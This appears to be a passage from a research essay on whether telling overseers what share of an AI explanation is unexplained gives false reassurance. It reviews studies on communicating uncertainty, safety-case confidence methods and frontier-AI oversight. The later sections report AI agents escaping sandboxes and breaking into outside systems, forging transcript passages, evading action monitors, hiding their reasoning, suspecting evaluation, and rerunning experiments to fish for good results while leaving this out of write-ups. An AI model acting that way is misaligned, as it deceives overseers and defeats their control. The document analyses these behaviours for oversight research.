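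Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 1999 that people can give a category a lower probability when the parts listed are unlikely. A developer who wanted to reassure people could therefore follow "20% unexplained" with a few far-fetched examples.

#### From estimates to decisions

Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 148 medical students to decide whether a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache should have a brain scan. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious conditions, including bleeding around the brain, 32% did.

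The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level, but with about 74 students in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time on an ordinary two-sided test. The students may also have taken the mention of bleeding as a hint from someone who knew more about the patient. The researchers answer that objection for some of their other experiments. In one, students gave survival and death in hospital probabilities that added up to 99%, which they wouldn't have done if merely being asked about an outcome made it seem more likely. That result doesn't rule out a hint in this experiment.

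*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on unpacking, in which listing the components of a trip's carbon emissions raised people's estimates of the total but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to taking the train. A loan officer might likewise think harder about what the chart leaves out and approve the loan anyway.

### Margins of error in the news

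Official statistics resemble a stated remainder in another way, because the organisation that produces the figure also admits how far it might be wrong. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments in the UK with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third said that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The average ratings across the three topics were:

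| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range and thought the number was less certain, but the small drop in trust was not statistically significant. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number by one point. Pooling the first four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimate that ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal warnings reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

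The verbal statement may have reduced trust more because it was less informative. The range shows that the unemployment figure is unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%. Someone who imagined a large error had good reason to trust the number less. If overseers react in the same way, "20% unexplained" will reduce their trust in the developer less than "part of this is unexplained". That could mean that the figure falsely reassures them, or that the vague wording alarms them more than it should.

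The results give less support to the idea that admitting a weakness makes a source more trusted than staying silent. Stating uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in the number or its source in any of the five experiments. For the reassurance hypothesis to hold, something more than candour must raise trust, such as the faith in numbers that some people showed when judging AI explanations, or the assumption that the other 80% must be sound.

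In the third experiment, trust depended on how the same uncertainty was written. People read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no significant effect on trust in the number, but adding "±99,000" instead cut it by about half a point. Perhaps the range saved people some arithmetic, or perhaps the symbol made the error look larger. In the fourth experiment, on migration, "±33,000" had no significant effect on trust, so the symbol may not always reduce it.

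#### The size of the error

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave different people the original range for unemployment, one half as wide or one twice as wide. The verbal versions used "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size of the error made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, though the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.055). This is the most worrying of the experiments for anyone who hopes that overseers will distinguish an unexplained remainder of 5% from one of 60%.

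The size of the stated error had a small, inconsistent effect on trust. People trusted the source more when the error was small (4.34) than when it was the original size (4.01). When the error was large, trust was 4.23, which did not differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that without anything to compare a range with, people couldn't tell whether it was wide or narrow.

The loan officer has the same problem with "20% unexplained". The figure might be excellent or terrible for that kind of system, and the developer may have picked the lowest of several measures. The developer could print the typical unexplained share for similar systems beside it, if everyone used the same measure. The experiment also showed each person only one range. An officer who sees 5% on one file and 60% on the next could compare the two, and might respond to size much more strongly than these readers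 did.

#### Success or warning?

Van der Bles and colleagues see their results as good news for organisations that want to be open about uncertainty. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues extended the work to COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021). With 10,519 people in several countries, they again found that numerical ranges did little harm to trust. That is a good result for a statistics office with reliable figures, which wants people to know the margin of error and still use the number.

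Stable trust looks less reassuring in the last of the 2020 experiments, which ran on the BBC News website. It used a real article reporting that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some of the 1,531 readers who took part saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the new figure. They rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than other readers did (3.56 out of 7, compared with 3.31), but trusted it just as much. The range included the previous figure of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all. Readers who understood this could still have rightly trusted the statisticians, but readers who skipped over the range would have given the same trust ratings. The experiment didn't ask readers whether they believed unemployment had risen.

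Average confidence can also stay almost the same when individuals' confidence changes a lot. In the first section's example, reading "20% unexplained" should worry an officer who had thought the explanation complete and reassure one who had guessed 60%. If both respond perfectly, their average confidence in the system rises by less than one point, which is almost the same result as if neither had read the label. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people what they had assumed beforehand or check whether their trust falls as the unexplained share grows.

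### Different kinds of uncertainty

A range around an unemployment figure and an unexplained part of an AI output are different kinds of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Gustafson and Rice distinguish four kinds: gaps in what scientists know, technical uncertainty such as error ranges and probabilities, disagreement between experts, and the uncertainty inherent in all science. They found that reporting disagreement tended to have negative effects, for example on trust or belief, while reporting technical uncertainty had mostly positive effects or none.

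"20% unexplained" looks like technical uncertainty because it is a number, but it describes a gap in knowledge. An error range shows how far the figure readers care about might be from the truth, whereas the unexplained 20% doesn't show how far the officer's score might be from a fair one. If officers respond mainly to the statement's numerical form, they should react as mildly as people do to error ranges, and so be calmer than they should be. If they respond to its meaning, the error-range results don't reliably predict their reaction.

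Van der Bles and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. They studied only the direct kind. An incomplete explanation is closer to the indirect kind, since it gives the officer less reason to trust the score but doesn't give a range for it.

Their participants also had nothing to decide, and a newspaper reader loses nothing by trusting an unemployment figure slightly too much. An officer who trusts a recommendation too much may lose the bank £200,000, so the officer has more reason to think about the number, but is also under more pressure to treat it as settled.

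### Listing the unknowns

The most encouraging evidence for disclosure comes from experiments in which people identified the gaps themselves. In their 2017 paper *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue that people are often overconfident because they neglect the evidence they lack. They first asked people to write down their thoughts while answering trivia questions with two possible answers, and to estimate the chance that each of their answers was right. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident.

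That could mean that careful people think about unknowns, so in two further studies the researchers told some participants to list unknowns before giving their confidence. For example, someone asked which of two cities is larger might write that they don't know whether the suburbs count. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence substantially, and it worked better than the standard advice to think of reasons why the other answer might be right.

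Listing unknowns also lowered people's confidence on subjects where they had been too confident, but not where they were already well calibrated or underconfident. It therefore avoids some of the harm of a fixed caveat, like the one in the earlier example of 100 loans, because the length and seriousness of the list depend on the question. But this difference between subjects doesn't establish that people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones within a subject.

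This would help with AI explanations only if overseers listed the gaps themselves and could think of the ones that matter. They would have to do the listing because the participants improved after searching for gaps, not after reading that gaps existed. Thinking of the right gaps may be harder. People answering trivia questions can often find holes in their own knowledge, but the unexplained part of a neural network may contain something no loan officer would imagine. An officer who lists three familiar worries might feel that the list is complete when, like a fault tree with missing branches, it leaves out other problems.

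Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare them at the same level of detail. At the bank, the officer could use a box below the chart to list two things the system might have used that the chart doesn't show. The officer can then check each one, so the list is useful even if the officer's sense of the risk is wrong.

### Confidence figures in safety cases

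Engineers have also tried to quantify what they don't know. In industries such as nuclear power, railways and aviation, a company may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company might claim that engineers have identified and dealt with every hazard, and cite tests and analyses for each one. A regulator has to decide whether to believe the argument. Some researchers have proposed methods that use experts' confidence in each part of the argument to calculate how much confidence the whole deserves.

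Several of these methods use Dempster–Shafer theory, in which the stated remainder is the share of belief an expert leaves uncommitted. An expert might assign 70% to a claim and 10% to its opposite, and leave 20% uncommitted because the evidence doesn't settle the question. The method then combines the figures for many claims into a single result, which also has an uncommitted share.

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in this way. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. The proponents rarely tested their methods with controlled experiments or against the history of real systems. They mostly gave an example in which the method produced a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could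 also produce implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

Suppose, for example, that engineers are 99% confident that they have dealt with nine hazards and 50% confident about a tenth. Averaging the ten figures gives 94%, which almost hides a serious weakness. Multiplying them gives 46%, which is the correct overall figure if the judgements are independent and every hazard has to be under control. The completeness and replacement scores of an attribution graph differ for much the same reason.

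If the engineers never think of the tenth hazard, the average rises to 99% and the product to 91%, so both methods give a higher score because a hazard was missed. A regulator who relied on either figure would make the same mistake as the people with the pruned fault tree, but with a calculation to support it.

The remainder of an AI explanation is better than this because it gets larger rather than smaller when someone overlooks a feature. Another team can also repeat the measurement, while confidence in a safety claim is an expert's opinion. But the remainder leaves things out too, such as the work done by attention, and a developer can't include a number for those without first finding a way to measure them.

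Graydon and Holloway studied whether the figures are trustworthy, not whether regulators trust them too much, so their review doesn't show that a number gives people false reassurance. Their standard of proof still applies to AI explanations, because a plausible example is not enough to justify a figure that people will use to approve a system. Someone would have to check whether systems with higher confidence scores in their safety cases later had fewer accidents, or whether AI systems with smaller unexplained remainders later turned out to have fewer serious faults.

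## What is known about overseers of advanced AI systems

Developers of the most capable AI models don't publish a standard figure for how much of an output is unexplained, so nobody can yet make that comparison for these models. Their overseers include the staff who decide whether to release them, outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and people who investigate failures. No known experiment has tested how any of these overseers respond when told how much of an output is unexplained. The evidence about them comes mostly from published documents.

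### What overseers have to read

In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, Anthropic wrote "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". It also judged that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. A reader can't tell from this wording whether the company put the chance of such goals at 0.1% or 5%. In the first section's example, the officer should approve only if the chance of a fault is below 4.8%, so a difference like this could change the officer's decision.

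Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers the company's experience with earlier models, its monitoring of training, and the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. One of those abilities is opaque reasoning, which is reasoning the model doesn't write down. This is a kind of unexplained computation, but Anthropic lists it as a capability to assess, not as a share of the model's behaviour. Replacement and completeness scores appear in research papers, while published judgements of risk look more like the sentence about Opus 4.6.

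Anthropic was more direct about what it couldn't explain after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wrote, "We could not identify a single root cause", and reported in the same sentence that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models. A reader could easily take this improvement as making up for the missing explanation, though a behaviour can become rarer without anyone knowing what caused it.

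The company also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This is a real example of experts missing a serious fault in a system they inspected. It doesn't show that they trusted the system too much, because even a good inspection misses some faults, and we don't know how likely they thought a fault was beforehand.

One published reaction to Anthropic's reports resembles what the reassurance hypothesis predicts. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the company's disclosures alarming, but his overall opinion improved moderately because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. That could be reasonable, just as an officer who had guessed 60% could reasonably be relieved to read "20% unexplained". But he made his view conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving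 out the worst, which readers outside the company can't check. He is also a commentator who was reacting to prose, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a percentage would affect someone who has to make a decision.

Investigators may have no explanation of the model's internal workings. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. They could not run the main model again, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation",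 "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Their absence suggests that the model's internal workings played no part in the published findings, although someone may still have examined them.

METR found that agents had successfully faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. That is only the share METR caught, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed, though an overseer could mistake the figure for an upper limit. A figure for how much of an output is unexplained has a similar weakness, since it leaves out whatever the method can't measure.

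### From complete explanations to monitors

Statements of how much of an AI output is unexplained may become less common. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' internal mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers learn less from reading what they write. Another is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

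In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that a complete explanation of a black-box model was ever a sensible goal. They argue that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would equal the original model, which would then not be a black box. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes.

The phrase "20% unexplained" makes sense only if there is a whole to explain. A monitor that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, but no unexplained remainder. These rates would be more useful to an overseer, because the calculation in the first section depends on the chance that a faulty system passes. But developers can measure a miss rate only on faults they have planted or already found. Lindsey also cautions that the team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be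 a primary line of defence.

One of the newer tools could measure how much a prose explanation leaves unexplained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words and another copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. The unexplained remainder is the share of variation in the activations that the second copy fails to reconstruct.

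However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward readable or true text. The two copies could in principle use a word in a way that a human reader would misunderstand, and the remainder would be small even though the text was misleading. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods and published them as case studies, from which an overseer can't tell how much the tool missed.

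### When clean tests count for less

Most oversight still depends on observing what models do and write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

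凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In one test before release, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

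AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An overseer who sees only the 45% figure will get a different impression from one who sees only the 16% figure. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

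If behaviour becomes less informative, mistakes about the unexplained part will matter more. Suppose that every system in the first section's example must now pass a separate behavioural test as well as the inspection, and that the two miss faults independently. The chance of a fault in a system that passes both is:

| Where the faults lie | Test catches 80% of faulty systems | Test catches 20% of faulty systems |
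|---|---|---|
| In proportion (20% in the remainder) | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Nine in ten in the remainder | 2.0% | 7.5% |

An overseer who wrongly takes "20% unexplained" to mean that 20% of faults lie in the unexplained part is too confident by about 1.4 percentage points with the good test and about 5 points with the poor one. This misreading does more harm when the overseer has less other evidence.

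AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. It also identifies more than 20 ways those techniques could get worse, and notes that some of this decline could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

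### Who calculates the remainder

The label "20% unexplained" doesn't show who calculated the number. Another team with access to the model can repeat a calculation based on a transcoder, but outside investigators may not get that access, as METR found. AI systems are also taking over more research, so a model may increasingly write the explanation and report what is missing from it.

Models' reports on their own work give reason for caution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training method. Neither came close to a recent human invention. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Their transcripts showed they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"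 but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

A model could make a remainder look smaller in the same way. Suppose the true figure is 20% and repeated measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the model measures it ten times and reports only the lowest result, that result will average about 15%. The model won't have made anything up, and an overseer who reads only the label can't tell that the result was selected. Owen and Bye similarly found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

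This is indirect evidence, because the models were trying to get a high score, not to describe gaps in an explanation. An AI system that nobody rewards for a low remainder would have less reason to look for one. Other research is more mixed. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a *Nature* news report, describes a research system built on Claude Opus 4.8. It worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system caught its own fabrications and didn't exploit loopholes in the task. But it reviewed its own work too leniently, and the papers' original authors gave its attempts overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

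Overseers would be safer if someone other than the model chose the measure in advance, recalculated the unexplained share on a sample of outputs and published every attempt. These steps would guard against selective reporting.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts who know how a remainder works still have to decide what to do about it, and they may not agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers compare research proposals that a language model had written. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, talked through their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. (The AI model Fable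 5 managed 60%.)

Even after discussion and careful selection, an experienced researcher would disagree with the benchmark on nearly one pair in four. Researchers might agree more about whether an unexplained remainder is acceptable, which is a different judgment from choosing a promising research project. But there are no known correct answers for that judgment either, and experts who agree could all be wrong. The experts AISI interviewed also disagreed about whether honeypots, which are staged scenarios meant to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide meaningful evidence. Two overseers could therefore read the same remainder and test results and reach opposite decisions, even if both understood the number correctly.

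Experts may also prefer one answer but judge another safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examines 26,804 choices between pairs of medical answers from language models, by clinicians who didn't know which model wrote which answer. Clinicians also scored answers separately for harmlessness and accuracy. The paper concludes that preferences are a poor guide to clinical safety. To learn whether stating how much is unexplained helps overseers, a developer should therefore ask them a specific question, such as whether a fault in the unexplained part could do serious harm, rather than which version of the report they prefer.

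The closest research on professionals who use explanations is on data scientists. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools, one based on Shapley values, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Developers might expect such people to interpret an unexplained remainder correctly. Interpretability researchers who built the tools might do better, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing benchmark doesn't show whether they would, because AI agents did the auditing.

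### How overseers differ from participants

Most experiments in the earlier sections lasted less than an hour and used members of the public. Overseers of frontier models differ from those participants in at least six ways.

| | Typical participants | Overseers of frontier models | Likely effect on false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Little or none in AI | Often specialists | Unclear |
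| Stakes | A small payment | Possible serious harm, and pressure to release | Unclear |
| Time | Minutes | Sometimes days, with much more to read | Unclear |
| Repeated exposure | One session | Many reports over several years | Stronger if the figure rarely changes |
| Feedback | Often after every answer | Late or never | Stronger |
| Faults | Often a fifth to half of the answers | Rare | Stronger |

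Expertise could reduce overtrust in some ways and increase it in others. A specialist who knows how far one graph's completeness and replacement scores can differ is unlikely to be impressed by either number alone. But, like the doctors in Han and colleagues' study, a specialist may still trust an explanation that looks right, such as an attribution graph that matches a favourite theory.

High stakes should make overseers more careful, but they also make delay expensive, which gives a company a reason to welcome any number that seems to put a limit on the problem. None of the experiments tested the same label at low and high stakes. Chen and colleagues' study of gig drivers, whose own earnings were at stake, comes closest. In that study, stated ranges were associated with higher trust.

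Some overseers have much more time than any participant did, but they also have far more to read. The Anthropic report that Mowshowitz read ran to 186 pages, which would take more than six hours at two minutes a page. An overseer with less time than that will probably start with the summary, which is more likely to include a percentage than its caveats. The difference between Chromik and colleagues' two groups is weak evidence that haste matters, but nobody has compared hurried and unhurried overseers.

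Someone who reads many reports can learn how much of an output is usually unexplained, which van der Bles and colleagues' readers had no chance to do. But a warning that looks the same every time becomes easy to skip. Ventura and colleagues saw no improvement in calibration over 15 cases, and there is no evidence about what happens over months or years.

Lack of feedback and the rarity of faults are more worrying because they reinforce each other. Suppose an overseer reviews one system a month, a tenth of the systems have a serious fault, and inspection misses 28% of the faulty ones, as in the first section. The overseer will approve a faulty system about once every three years, and will find out only if it causes an incident that someone traces to the fault. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, nearly half of the people who saw reversed confidence scores failed to learn, even with immediate feedback.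 In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, people's trust in the most accurate system did not fall when its highlights were random. Both results suggest that overseers of a mostly reliable system would be slow to notice that a remainder was misleading them.

Incidents do eventually provide feedback. After the Claude break-ins, Anthropic added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without exceeding its permitted scope. These tests should help catch the same fault if it recurs, but they may not help with a different one. As in the earlier example of repaired systems, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that existing methods don't detect.

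### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

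Under the original Act, these duties would begin to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 would cover few of the decisions discussed here. The credit-scoring category covers individuals, so a loan to a haulage company would normally fall outside it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which would apply to a laboratory deciding whether to release one. Where Article 14 does apply, it doesn't require a figure for the unexplained part of an output. A provider might still include one to help overseers understand a system's limitations, but if the figure gave them false reassurance, it would work against the requirement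 on automation bias.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning label didn't reliably reduce a flattering chatbot's influence, so knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it.
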